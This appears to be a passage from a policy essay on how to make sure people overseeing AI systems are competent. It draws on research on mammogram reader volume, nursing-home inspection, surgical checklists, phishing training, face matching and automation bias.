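American results are similar. The Group Health Research Institute reported on 120 radiologists who interpreted 783,965 screening mammograms. Those who read more mammograms had fewer false positives without missing more cancers. Detection was highest among radiologists for whom at least one mammogram in five was diagnostic, meaning it was taken to investigate a symptom or an earlier abnormality, so the kind of practice may matter as well as the amount.

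*Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* reports a smaller experiment in which 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms. Those who routinely read mammograms caught 85% of the cancers, and those who didn't caught 84%. But the non-routine readers wrongly flagged 44% of the healthy cases, compared with 34% for the routine readers. These rates give a d′ (a measure of how well readers distinguish cancers from healthy cases) of about 1.2 for the non-routine readers and 1.4 for the routine ones.

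Other research is less consistent. *A machine learning model based on readers' characteristics to predict their performances* lists five studies in which readers with higher volumes caught a larger share of cancers, and eight that found no such link. Findings on false alarms also conflict, and one study found that busier readers had more. According to *A survey by the European Society of Breast Imaging on radiologists' preferences*, readers in Norway did best at between 4,000 and 10,000 mammograms a year and tended to miss more cancers above that, possibly because of fatigue and time pressure. A rule with a minimum but no maximum could therefore push some people past the point where extra practice helps. A caseworker with an unmanageable caseload could also be past that point while easily meeting the minimum.

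### Would raising the minimum help?

Even where people who read more mammograms do better, the extra reading may not be the reason. *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* offers three explanations. Practice may improve judgement, longer sessions may help readers settle into the task, or managers may give more work to people who already read well. If the last is right, requiring a weak reader to go from 2,000 mammograms a year to 5,000 would only expose more women to that reader's mistakes. The researchers could not adjust for years of experience, and they stress that their data can't establish the cause.

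Group Health Research Institute describes a simulation of raising the minimum number of screening mammograms that American radiologists must read. A minimum of 1,000 a year would spare more than 71,000 women a year an unnecessary work-up, and a minimum of 1,500 would spare more than 117,000, without reducing cancer detection. These estimates depend on more accurate radiologists reading the women's mammograms. But 38% of the radiologists in the study read fewer than 1,500 mammograms a year. If many of them stopped instead of reading more, some women could lose access to screening.

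The English data also suggest that suitable training in the particular task can replace a medical degree. In England, mammograms are interpreted by doctors and also by radiographers, who normally take the images, after further training. Of the 759 readers, 235 were "advanced practitioner" radiographers, who found as many cancers as the doctors without recalling more women. Another 79 were consultant radiographers, who found as many cancers but recalled somewhat more women. American law, which allows only doctors to interpret mammograms, would have excluded all 314. The comparison doesn't adjust for the readers' experience.

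Another argument for a high minimum is that nobody can judge a reader who has seen too few cancers. Burnside, Lin and colleagues (2014), in *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance*, took 2.4 cancers found per 1,000 mammograms as the lowest acceptable rate. They calculated that a typical American reader, who finds 4.4 per 1,000, needs to read 2,770 mammograms before anyone can be 95% confident that the reader clears that threshold. Judging whether the same reader recalls too many women takes only 120 mammograms, because recalls are much more common than cancers.

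A typical reader who did the American minimum of 480 mammograms a year would find about two cancers a year. This reader would have a 38% chance of finding one or none through luck alone, and so falling below the threshold. They would need nearly six years to reach 2,770 mammograms, while someone who read 5,000 a year would need less than seven months. When Burnside and colleagues examined four experienced American doctors, two fell below the threshold in one of three years, but all four clearly passed when the three years were combined.

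This matters for any AI law that relies on employers' records of overrides and errors. If a system rarely makes serious mistakes, an overseer's record will contain too few to distinguish skill from luck. Waiting several years for more data would not help much, because the overseer and the system will both have changed.

### Testing readers on known cases

Britain gets around this problem with a scheme called PERFORMS, which has tested its screening readers for more than 30 years. A typical set contains 60 difficult cases, about a third of them with cancer, and the organisers already know the answers from biopsies or years of follow-up. A reader sees about 20 cancers in one set, as many as a typical American reader on the minimum volume would find in roughly ten years.

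*Breast imaging readers' performance in the PERFORMS test-set based assessment scheme*, by Michalopoulou, Darker and colleagues, describes a scheme in which every reader in the NHS screening programme must take part. Readers get immediate feedback on each case and later learn how they compare with their colleagues. The organisers contact those who do exceptionally badly and offer them training and support.

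Michalopoulou and colleagues gave a PERFORMS set to 110 professional mammogram readers from six countries who were taking part in a breast screening trial. On average, the readers caught 74% of the cancers, but individual scores ranged from 0 to 100%, and three readers caught fewer than one in five. The set contained only 18 breasts with cancer, so an average reader could score anywhere from about 50 to 95% by chance, but bad luck can't plausibly explain the lowest scores. Only 41% of those invited took the test, and the full group may have done worse if weaker readers were more likely to decline.

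A test is useful only if it predicts how people do at work, and PERFORMS does so only weakly. Among 452 mammogram readers in England, the correlation between cancer detection in the test and in real screening was 0.18, so test scores accounted for only about 3% of the variation in real detection. The correlation is low partly because the real figures are unreliable. Someone who reads 4,500 mammograms over three years will find about 35 cancers, and chance alone can easily move that total by six in either direction.

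The test was more informative about the weakest readers. The 56 readers with an exceptionally low score on at least one set found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women in real screening, compared with 7.9 for the other readers. That difference is large enough to justify reviewing a reader's work after one such score, but not dismissing them.

The English programme uses the test in roughly this way. *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice*, updated in 2024, tells readers to compare their test results with their real-life data every year. At their annual appraisal they also discuss how many women they recalled, how many cancers they found and how many they missed but the other reader caught. American facilities must audit their results too, but Burnside and colleagues note that the law doesn't require individual doctors to meet any performance standard.

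Tests may also teach people something, but the evidence is limited. *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* followed 41 readers before and after they began using such tests. Those who caught more cancers in the test tended to improve more in real screening, but they also tended to have more false alarms in the test. So some of the readers who improved may have been more willing to recall women, and might have improved without the test.

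### Devices that contain AI

Medical devices that contain AI are subject to both these rules and the newer AI rules. A German hospital that buys AI software that qualifies as a medical device must instruct its staff in using the software and support their AI literacy. From August 2028, it must also appoint competent overseers if the software counts as high-risk under the AI Act.

American mammography rules require doctors to have eight hours of training in a new "modality", or type of imaging, before they interpret its images on their own. A program that marks suspicious areas on an ordinary digital mammogram may not count as a new modality, so a radiologist might be able to start using it without that training. Even if the training were required, it wouldn't help much if it covered the program's menus and settings but not the cancers the program tends to miss.

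In June 2026 the FDA finalised guidance on when manufacturers should send it data from tests with users. Under the draft, a new device with critical tasks fell into the category that called for such data, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (2026). The final version adds a step in which the manufacturer considers how complex the user interface is, how long people have used it for the same purpose, and whether existing safeguards are adequate.

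Relying on an interface's record of trouble-free use is a reasonable way to avoid repeating tests of a familiar infusion pump. It could work less well for AI, because an update can change which cancers a program misses without changing the interface. A manufacturer could then point to years of trouble-free use, even though the radiologists had learned to watch for the old version's mistakes.

PERFORMS could help fill this gap. Researchers have already used its cases to compare an AI system with 552 human readers, and Radiology Business reports that they found no difference in cancer detection. The AI caught 91% of cancers and correctly cleared 77% of the other cases, compared with 90% and 76% for the average human reader. The cases the AI got wrong would make a good test for the people who oversee it. The organisers could show readers those cases with the AI's verdict, mix in others it got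 right, and choose new ones after each major update to the AI. The NHS already tests its readers regularly, so it could add this test for much less than a welfare office would spend to create its first one.

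## When competence requirements become box-ticking

A hospital that logs attendance at pump demonstrations invites box-ticking, which means meeting a requirement on paper without achieving its purpose. Supporters of broad duties expect specified thresholds to lead to box-ticking because employers will collect certificates, while supporters of thresholds expect the same of broad duties because employers will write policies and declare themselves compliant. Evidence supports both predictions.

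### Why effort moves to the paperwork

Suppose the welfare office has to show an inspector that its reviewers of benefit claims are competent. A certificate from a one-hour online video costs €50 per reviewer, and 20 hours of practice on past claims costs €1,000. If the inspector accepts either, the office saves €950 by buying the video. It will pay for the practice only if

b + q × F > €950

where b is what a competent reviewer is worth to the office itself, q is the chance that a check reveals an incompetent one, and F is the penalty. An inspector who looks only at certificates makes q zero, so the penalty no longer matters. The value of b may also be low, because claimants bear most of the cost of missed errors. Nobody in the office has to be dishonest for this to happen. A manager with a fixed budget spends it on what the inspector will ask to see.

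*Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007), a study of nursing-home regulation in the United States, England and Australia, uses the term "ritualism" for keeping up a required procedure while losing sight of its goal. In one American home, the researchers saw a rat and learned that many residents had been getting their sleeping pills at 8 in the morning for three weeks. A doctor and a pharmacist had signed blank record sheets. Inspectors had earlier ordered the home to put goals in its residents' care plans, and it had added them, including one that a resident would smoke in their room only three days a week.

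Braithwaite and colleagues draw on Michael Power, an accounting scholar who argued in 1997 that society "invests too heavily in shallow rituals of verification" and neglects other ways of understanding organisations. He also wrote of "rituals of comfort", and in nursing homes each level comforts the one above it. Care assistants fill in forms for the nurses, who reassure the administrator, who reassures the inspector, whose agency reassures the politicians. Each of them can truthfully report that the documents are in order even when the care is terrible.

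### Thirty-one standards against more than five hundred

Nursing homes also offer a rare comparison between broad and detailed rules. From 1987, Australian inspectors judged homes against 31 broad standards, including one on a "homelike environment". By 1986, American inspectors had more than 500 federal rules to check, and most also checked state rules.

The American rules had multiplied because almost everyone had a reason to want more precision. When inspectors rated two similar homes differently under a vague rule, the industry complained that this was unfair, and consumer groups complained that nobody could enforce the rule. Splitting the rule into two narrower ones pleased both groups, and a few years later the process would start again.

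Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, expected Australia's vague nursing home standards to produce erratic ratings. They tested this by measuring reliability, which is whether different inspectors give the same home the same ratings. In about 50 homes in two states, an experienced nurse inspected at the same time as the government team. The nurse and the team did not discuss the standards, and each rated every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required" before comparing results. Earlier American studies had sent two teams to the same homes.

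| Study | Result |
|---|---|
| Australia, about 50 homes | Reliability of 0.93 for total scores, where 1 is perfect. Same rating for "homelike environment" in 88% of homes |
| Wisconsin, 20 homes | State and federal teams both cited only 8% of the 437 violations that either found |
| Tennessee, 21 homes | The second team cited 25% of the rules that the first had cited |
| New York and Massachusetts, 13 homes | Both teams cited 58% of the violations |

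Braithwaite and Braithwaite, who also watched more than 100 inspections in the two countries, think the main reason is the limit on how much an inspector can keep in mind. Australian teams discussed the evidence on each of the 31 standards. American teams looked for problems, searched for a rule number to attach to each one, and ticked "met" for everything else. In one home, the food was so bad that the team wanted a dietician to examine it two weeks later. For that reason, they reported to the federal government that the home met all the dietary rules, which was the opposite of what they believed.

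Homes could also learn from the detailed instructions for inspectors what to fake. One administrator explained, "You can achieve paper compliance without real compliance." If inspectors counted the residents at an activity, staff could wheel in people who were asleep.

Braithwaite and Braithwaite raise some of the objections to the comparison themselves. All the samples were small. The Australian study compared inspectors only within the same state, and the researchers suspected that ratings differed between states. A longer list of rules also gives two inspectors more ways to file the same problem under different rules. Braithwaite and Braithwaite accept this but regard it as a defect of long lists, since inconsistent ratings harm a home whatever their cause.

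The American and Australian figures also measure agreement differently. Suppose two inspectors rate 31 standards and each finds ten problems, seven of which are the same. They agree on 25 of the 31 standards, or 81%, but on only 7 of the 13 problems, or 54%. The American figures use the second measure, so the table exaggerates the gap. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because Australian agreement stayed high in statistics that correct for chance agreement.

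A more serious objection is that two inspectors can agree and both be wrong. The Australian teams rated 94% of homes as meeting the standard on pain, but the researchers believed they saw residents in needless pain whom the inspectors had missed. American inspectors also watched nurses hand out medicines and often found error rates of 10% or more, a problem that Australian visits failed to uncover. This check, which is close to a performance test, was one of the most useful parts of the American system. The comparison is therefore good evidence against long lists of rules, but not against a precise test of a dangerous task.

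The Australian standards also benefited from training. About 93% of the people who ran Australian nursing homes had taken a course on the standards, which gave them the kind of shared understanding that Black thinks principles depend on. A phrase like "necessary competence" does not yet have that shared understanding behind it.

### Surgical checklists before and after Ontario's mandate

A procedure can also work well for volunteers but achieve little once a government expects everyone to adopt it. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items intended to improve communication and make care more consistent. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports that after eight hospitals around the world introduced the checklist, complications fell from 11% to 7% and deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%.

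In July 2010, Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist, and the overall rate they reported from then on never fell below 98%. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared surgical outcomes at 101 hospitals in three months before adoption and three months after it, covering more than 200,000 operations. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

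The figures are consistent with a fall of up to a fifth in the odds of death, but not with the near-halving that Haynes and colleagues found. Ontario's low overall death rate doesn't explain the difference. Among patients who stayed in hospital, the death rate before the checklist was slightly higher than in the earlier study, and it fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%.

One possible explanation is that staff completed the form without doing what it described. Ontario did not require teams to train together, and hospitals reported their own compliance. Urbach and colleagues had no direct observations of the operating rooms, but other researchers have compared records with practice. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* reports on 45 video-recorded gynaecological operations. Staff had completed 89% of the checklist items according to the patients' records, but 47% according to the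 video. The teams had always carried out the first two of the three phases in some form, so an observer who checked only whether they had used the checklist would have missed most of the problem.

Similarly, hospitals in Colorado had reported that using the checklist was standard practice. Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues sent trained observers into ten hospitals and found that practice fell short of those reports (*Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, 2015).

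Another explanation is that the checklist never worked as well as the first study suggested. Haynes and colleagues compared results before and after its introduction, without a randomised control group, and the staff may have taken more care because they knew researchers were studying them. However, clinicians who had helped introduce the checklist in Canada criticised the Ontario study's methods in an article on Longwoods, a health-care publisher's site, and feared the study would do patients a disservice. They knew the programme well but had a stake in its success.

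Ontario's results alone therefore don't prove box-ticking. They do show that near-perfect reported compliance was poor evidence that surgery had become safer.

### Security training that staff closed at once

Most large employers train staff to recognise phishing, fraudulent messages that trick people into clicking a link or giving away a password. Spotting one is a little like spotting a wrong AI recommendation, because both look ordinary and arrive while people are busy with something else. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) studied two kinds of training at UC San Diego Health, a large American health-care organisation. The organisation sent simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees over eight months. Employees knew about the exercises but not when to expect them.

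Every employee also had to take an online security course once a year, and on average about 84% were up to date. Those who had finished it in the past month clicked on the fake links about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year before. This suggests that the course did little to help anyone resist these emails. The comparison had no untrained group, so the course could instead have given everyone a benefit that lasted for years, but that is less likely because earlier studies found that such knowledge fades within months.

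The second kind of training appeared on screen as soon as someone clicked. The organisation randomly assigned employees to one of four versions of the lesson or to a control group that saw only an error page. The trained groups' failure rate was on average 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's, a real but small effect, perhaps because few people read the lesson. In each version, more than a third of sessions ended immediately, and people completed only 24% of sessions overall. Those who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click later, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

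Making people finish the lesson might not help much. The annual course was compulsory, and Ho and colleagues suspect that making a course compulsory can encourage people to get through it without paying attention.

The study also shows how an employer could improve its test results without improving anyone's skill. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a fake email about resetting their Outlook account, while 31% clicked on one about the vacation policy. An employer who sent the vacation email in January and the Outlook one in June could report a 94% fall in clicks.

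### Broad duties produce paperwork too

In the 2000s, Australian regulators began to expect nursing homes to demonstrate "continuous improvement", but let them choose how to achieve it. Homes responded by keeping logs, with columns for the problem, the planned action, the person responsible and the completion date. Braithwaite and colleagues found that many entries recorded jobs such as fixing a loose handrail, which did nothing to fix the system that let things keep breaking. One inspector called this a "huge paper shuffle". Another complained that homes thought any survey showing happy residents was enough.

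The duty did some good. It led some homes to bring in consultants who could measure residents' pain properly, and Braithwaite and colleagues thought homes were more interested in improving than they had been in the 1980s and 1990s. A log can therefore be partly a ritual and still lead someone to look at a real problem.

Employers could easily respond in the same way to the EU's duty to appoint overseers with the "necessary competence". The welfare office might write a ten-page competence policy, ask each manager to sign a statement that their reviewers comply with it, and reissue it every January with only the date changed. Several UK financial firms already describe their annual staff certificates as a formality. A signed statement can be even weaker evidence of competence than a course certificate, which at least shows that the reviewer opened the video.

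An inspector who enforces a broad duty can reject such a statement, but needs the time and confidence to argue. After visiting the home with the rat, the American inspectors thought it should probably close. They took only weak action because a nursing-home lawyer had recently given them a hard time over another case and they didn't want to go through that again.

### What makes decay likely

The cases from nursing homes, hospitals and security training suggest several warning signs that apply to both approaches, though nobody has tested a list of such signs for AI oversight.

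| Condition | With a specified threshold | With a broad duty |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of competence costs much less than competence. | A one-hour video counts as training. | A manager's signature counts as an assessment. |
| The inspector has too much to check. | The inspector counts 400 certificates. | The inspector reads the policy but watches nobody work. |
| The employer supplies the evidence about itself. | The office sets and marks its own examination. | The office surveys its reviewers' confidence. |
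| Honest results cause trouble. | The office chooses an easy test so that nobody fails. | The office stops counting missed errors. |
| The people harmed can't see the failure. | Claimants know only that a certified reviewer checked their case. | Claimants know only that the office has a policy. |

When people fear the consequences of honest reporting, the records that others rely on can become inaccurate. In a Sydney nursing home, residents were falling unusually often, but some care staff picked them up without recording the fall because they feared blame. A committee worked out from the few records it had that unsafe footwear was one cause, and asked relatives to give residents proper shoes. Staff became more willing to report falls once they saw that a report could lead to new shoes instead of a reprimand. Caseworkers might similarly report errors they had missed if the usual response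 were a clearer screen or more time per file.

### Looking behind the record

One way to expose box-ticking is to start with a person and work back to the paperwork. During a follow-up visit to an Australian nursing home, an inspector noticed an old dressing that was curling at the edges. The resident said no nurse had checked the wound since the dressing was put on. The inspector found no mention of the wound in the incident report, then found gaps in the wound records of two other residents, one of whom had recently died. The acting head nurse insisted the care was good and only the documentation had lapsed. The inspector recorded a breach because the home wasn't following its own policy. The finding was still about records, even though the inspection was careful and started from something the records had left out.

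An inspector of AI oversight could do the same with a claimant who won an appeal, asking who reviewed the original recommendation, how long they spent on it and whether they opened the payslips. This works only for errors that somebody has already discovered, and many claimants never appeal.

Planting known errors in reviewers' ordinary files makes a performance test harder to prepare for and also avoids that problem. Suppose the office gives each reviewer one planted error a day for 20 working days. At their usual rates, Reviewer A would catch about 16 of the 20 and Reviewer B about 2. If the pass mark were 10, A would fail through bad luck about once in 1,800 such months, and B would almost never pass.

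The office would also have to watch for reviewers who pass by overriding everything. It can check how often they override the AI in their ordinary files, without finding out the right answer to each one, because most of the AI's recommendations are correct. If 5% are wrong, A would override about 23% of ordinary files and B about 2%. Someone who overrode 70% would clearly be rejecting many good recommendations.

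Surprise is important but can be hard to preserve. A 1997 Australian reform required inspectors to give nursing homes notice even of spot checks, so inspectors often telephoned from the car park. An outside body could supply the planted errors so that managers wouldn't know when to expect them either. It would have to keep the difficulty of the errors steady from month to month, or the office's results could improve just because the errors had become easier to spot.

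## Whether people can be trained or selected to catch AI errors

A welfare office can find out which of its reviewers miss errors by planting known ones. Requiring such a test makes sense only if people differ reliably in how well they catch errors, and if employers can improve detection by training staff, choosing them differently or changing how they work. Psychologists have run experiments on these questions for about 30 years. Some of the most useful involve doctors who consult chatbots and officials who compare faces.

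### Doctors with 20 hours of AI training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. The other half received the suggestions unaltered.

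Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). Doctors given unaltered advice made the correct first-choice diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given flawed advice.

These averages understate the harm from flawed advice, because both groups saw sound advice on three of the cases. If the groups did equally well on those, the doctors given flawed advice on the other three got only about 62% of them right. They still usually reached the right diagnosis, perhaps partly because some never looked at the advice. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

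The trial shows that 20 hours of training does not make doctors immune to wrong advice. A law that required 20 hours would have approved all 44 doctors in the trial. But the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. Untrained doctors might have got only 40% of the altered cases right, or the same 62% as the trained doctors. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to take the course or not, then give half of each group flawed advice.

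No group worked without AI either, so part of the gap may come from missing out on good advice rather than being misled by bad advice. Good advice can improve performance a lot. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial of 58 AI-trained doctors in Pakistan, doctors with access to a language model scored 71.4% and those without it scored 42.6%. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it.

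*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes an earlier trial of 50 physicians that found a much smaller benefit. Access to a model raised the score only from 74% to 76%, which was not statistically significant. The larger gain in Pakistan may not be due to AI training, because the doctors there scored far lower without AI and so had more room to improve, and neither trial assigned the training at random.

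### Reviewers who look equally good until the AI is wrong

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
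|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups scored within three points of each other. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. A test in which the AI was always right would have missed this difference almost completely. A performance test for overseers therefore has to show them the AI's suggestions, including some wrong ones.

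The result gives some support to a threshold based on years of experience. But when the AI was wrong, more than half of the very experienced group's ratings were wrong too, so such a threshold would still admit many people who follow bad advice. The radiologists faced an invented system that was wrong in 30% of the later cases, so the figures show how far they could be misled but not how often this happens in hospitals.

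### Passport officers and the courses they take

Face matching is a good subject for studying training because the right answer is known and the task hardly changes. In *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching* (2014), White, Kemp and colleagues asked 30 Australian passport officers to compare people standing in front of them with identity photos. The photos were only a few days old, and the officers used no recognition software. They accepted 14% of the photos that showed someone else and rejected 6% of the valid ones. On a standard face-matching test they scored 79%, about the same as the general population's 81%.

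Nearly all the officers had taken a short course in comparing faces feature by feature, and on average they had more than eight years' experience. Those with longer service did no better. White and colleagues suggest that officers rarely learn whether their decisions were right, so practice teaches them little.

*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested people on the output of a face recognition system. The system searched more than a million passport photos and displayed the eight that looked most like the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to decide whether any of the eight showed the applicant and, if so, which one. Half of the lists contained a match.

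Passport officers who did this task about 60 times a day got 48% of the lists right, the same as untrained students and members of the public. Individual scores across the whole experiment ranged from 20% to 85%, so skill differed widely and measurably, but neither job title nor years of service predicted it.

Many agencies rely on courses to improve people's ability to compare facial images, and some treat attendance as proof of competence. In *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019) tested four courses by measuring people's accuracy before and after training and comparing it with a control group's.

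| Course | Trainees | Change in accuracy compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Two 1-hour online courses | 60 students | No gain on any of three tests |
| Half a day in person | 204 staff of an Australian government agency | No gain on any of three tests |
| Three days in person | 32 police officers and civilian staff in the UK | Small gains on two tests with good photos, but none on images typical of their casework |

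After the half-day course, 93% of trainees believed they had become more accurate. An employer who judged the course by asking them would have concluded that it was highly effective.

This counts against a law that requires a fixed number of training hours, and almost as much against a broad duty, because agencies with a serious interest in catching impostors had chosen these courses, which followed international guidelines. The agencies had no test before and after the training. A rule requiring one would have exposed the problem, whether or not it also specified the hours.

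### Long practice and natural talent

One group of passport staff, the facial examiners, did much better on the lists of eight faces. They investigate suspected fraud and spend much of their day comparing faces in detail. They generally train for longer than other staff and get mentoring and feedback from senior colleagues. Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, later gave the same test to seven "super-recognisers", people with an extraordinary natural ability to identify faces.

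| Group | Number tested | Preparation | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | None | 48% |
| Ordinary passport officers | 24 | Limited training, 8 years' service on average | 48% |
| Facial examiners | 7 | Extensive training, 4 years' service on average | 69% |
| Super-recognisers | 7 | None, but selected for ability | 76% |

The examiners had served about half as long as the ordinary officers, so time in the job can't explain their advantage. They were also no more or less likely than the others to say there was a match, so they were better at telling faces apart, not just more cautious. But there were only seven examiners, so their true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 85%, and the difference between them and the super-recognisers could easily be due to chance.

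It is also unclear how much of the examiners' skill comes from practice. People who are good with faces may be more likely to become examiners and to stay, and motivation may matter too. *Solving the Border Control Problem* points out that in another experiment examiners beat students on all three tests, but beat untrained colleagues from their own organisation on only one. Randomly assigning ordinary officers to a year of mentoring could settle the question, and would be more useful to a regulator than another test of a half-day course.

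A larger comparison gives similar results. Towler and colleagues used an international proficiency test with 20 difficult pairs of photos. They scored people by how well their ratings separated pairs showing the same person from pairs showing two people; guessing would score 50%. The 16 examiners averaged 91%, the 37 super-recognisers 88% and the 106 novices 76%. Forensic laboratories that submitted joint answers from teams of two to seven people averaged 97%.

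The examiners reported spending an average of 8.7 hours on the test, or 26 minutes per pair, while super-recognisers took about 3 minutes. At the examiners' pace, a day's work of 60 comparisons would take 26 hours. Their method suits a disputed identification in a criminal case but is too slow for a queue at a border. However, super-recognisers were sometimes highly confident that two different people were the same person, a mistake the examiners never made. *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (Hahn, Tang and colleagues, 2022) also found that super-recognisers' judgements clustered at the confident end of the scale. An employer choosing between the two groups therefore needs to know which mistakes matter most.

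A general aptitude test may pick the wrong individuals, although selecting for talent looks cheap and effective. In *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement*, Ramon and Vowels (2026) studied volunteers from the roughly 18,000 officers of the Berlin police. Of the 270 who completed every test, 68 met laboratory criteria for super-recognisers. As a group, these 68 outscored the other 202 on all five parts of a test built from real police images, by 0.42 to 1.34 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen super-recogniser would beat a randomly chosen colleague from the other group 62% to 83% of the time, depending on the part.

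The laboratory tests are good enough to improve a large team but not to decide whether an individual officer can do the job. Ramon and Vowels recommend also testing people on material relevant to their profession. If a law required overseers to be "certified super-recognisers", the certificate would have the same weakness as a diploma, though to a lesser degree.

Face recognition is also unusual in that ability seems to be strongly heritable, which may be why selection works so well compared with short courses. Checking a benefit claim depends much more on knowledge that people can learn, such as which kinds of income count.

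### Selection and training in one experiment

*Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) compared training and selection on a different task. Participants looked at one face at a time and judged whether it was a real photo or AI-generated. Half of the 160 faces were fake. Some participants first had about five minutes of training, which pointed out typical flaws, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or an odd hairline, and gave them ten practice faces with feedback.

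The table shows the average d′ for telling fakes from real photos. A negative d′ means people called fakes real more often than they called real photos real.

| | No training | Five minutes of training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | −0.49 (61 people) | −0.07 (70 people) |
| Super-recognisers | 0.02 (63 people) | 0.74 (76 people) |

Selection alone raised d′, a measure of how well people tell fakes from real photos, by about 0.5, and training alone raised it by about 0.4. Only the trained super-recognisers did better than guessing, and even they caught just 64% of the fakes and wrongly flagged more than a third of the real photos.

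Five minutes of training helped people tell fakes from real photos, while half a day of training in face comparison did nothing, probably because the short session taught people specific flaws to look for. Training on a particular AI system's known mistakes might work too. For example, a caseworker who learns that the system misreads payslips from people with two jobs knows to check those payslips. This favours a rule that requires employers to find out how their system fails and train people on those failures, over one that specifies the length of the course.

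The benefits of such training may not last. Gray and colleagues tested people immediately after the session, and the advice stops working once a newer generator no longer produces middle teeth. The trained groups were also separate samples rather than randomly assigned groups, and they spent nearly twice as long on each face, so some of the improvement may have come from looking harder. In a second experiment, where people saw a real and a fake face side by side, the gains from training were about half as large.

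### Practising with a system that fails

Researchers tried training people on failures long before language models. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), had engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, it also failed during training, raising no alarm for two of the ten faults.

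In the main session, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only received a warning, 80% failed to notice the miss in time, compared with 18% of those who had practised with missed alarms. When the aid missed another fault later, the figures were 22% and 18%, apparently because the warned students had learned more from the first miss than from the warning.

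The aid also gave a false diagnosis for the last fault, and 74% of the students followed it. Practice with missed alarms made no difference to whether they did. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, students who had practised with false diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but watched no more closely for missed alarms. Practice seems to protect people mainly against the kind of failure they have experienced.

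Only 23 students completed the experiment, so the percentages are rough. But most of the students who had been warned about automation bias still failed to catch the first missed alarm, so a law that merely requires employers to tell overseers about the bias may not be enough. The results favour the approach of American nuclear plants, which analyse a job and then build practice around the events it involves. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey add in *Misuse of automation* that failures affect people more strongly than experience of a system working well, so including a few failures in training may help considerably.

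Bahner and colleagues also found that about a fifth of the students who followed the false diagnosis had first looked at all the information they needed to reject it. So if a log records that a caseworker opened the payslips, an inspector still can't be sure that the caseworker compared the figures.

Later reviews disagree about whether instruction helps. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concludes that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which affects experts as well as novices. But *Check the box!*, a study of AI in recruitment, describes a flight simulation in which people who were taught about the bias and encouraged to verify the system did better than a control group. Both can be true if instruction reduces the bias without eliminating it. A legislator can then reasonably require training, but not assume that trained people are free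 of the bias.

### Making people answer for their decisions

If overseers miss errors because they don't bother to check, accountability might help more than teaching. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues were among the first to test this, in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996). According to *Check the box!*, people in flight simulations were less prone to automation bias when they were responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

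In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, regardless of what the researchers had told them, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely both to feel accountable and to check. In a more recent experiment on screening job applicants, telling people that the AI could make errors led them to verify more, while telling them that they were responsible did not.

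The experiments offer weak support for relying on personal accountability to produce competent overseers. They made the person doing the checking accountable, whereas the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime puts most of the pressure on a more senior manager, so they don't test that regime directly.

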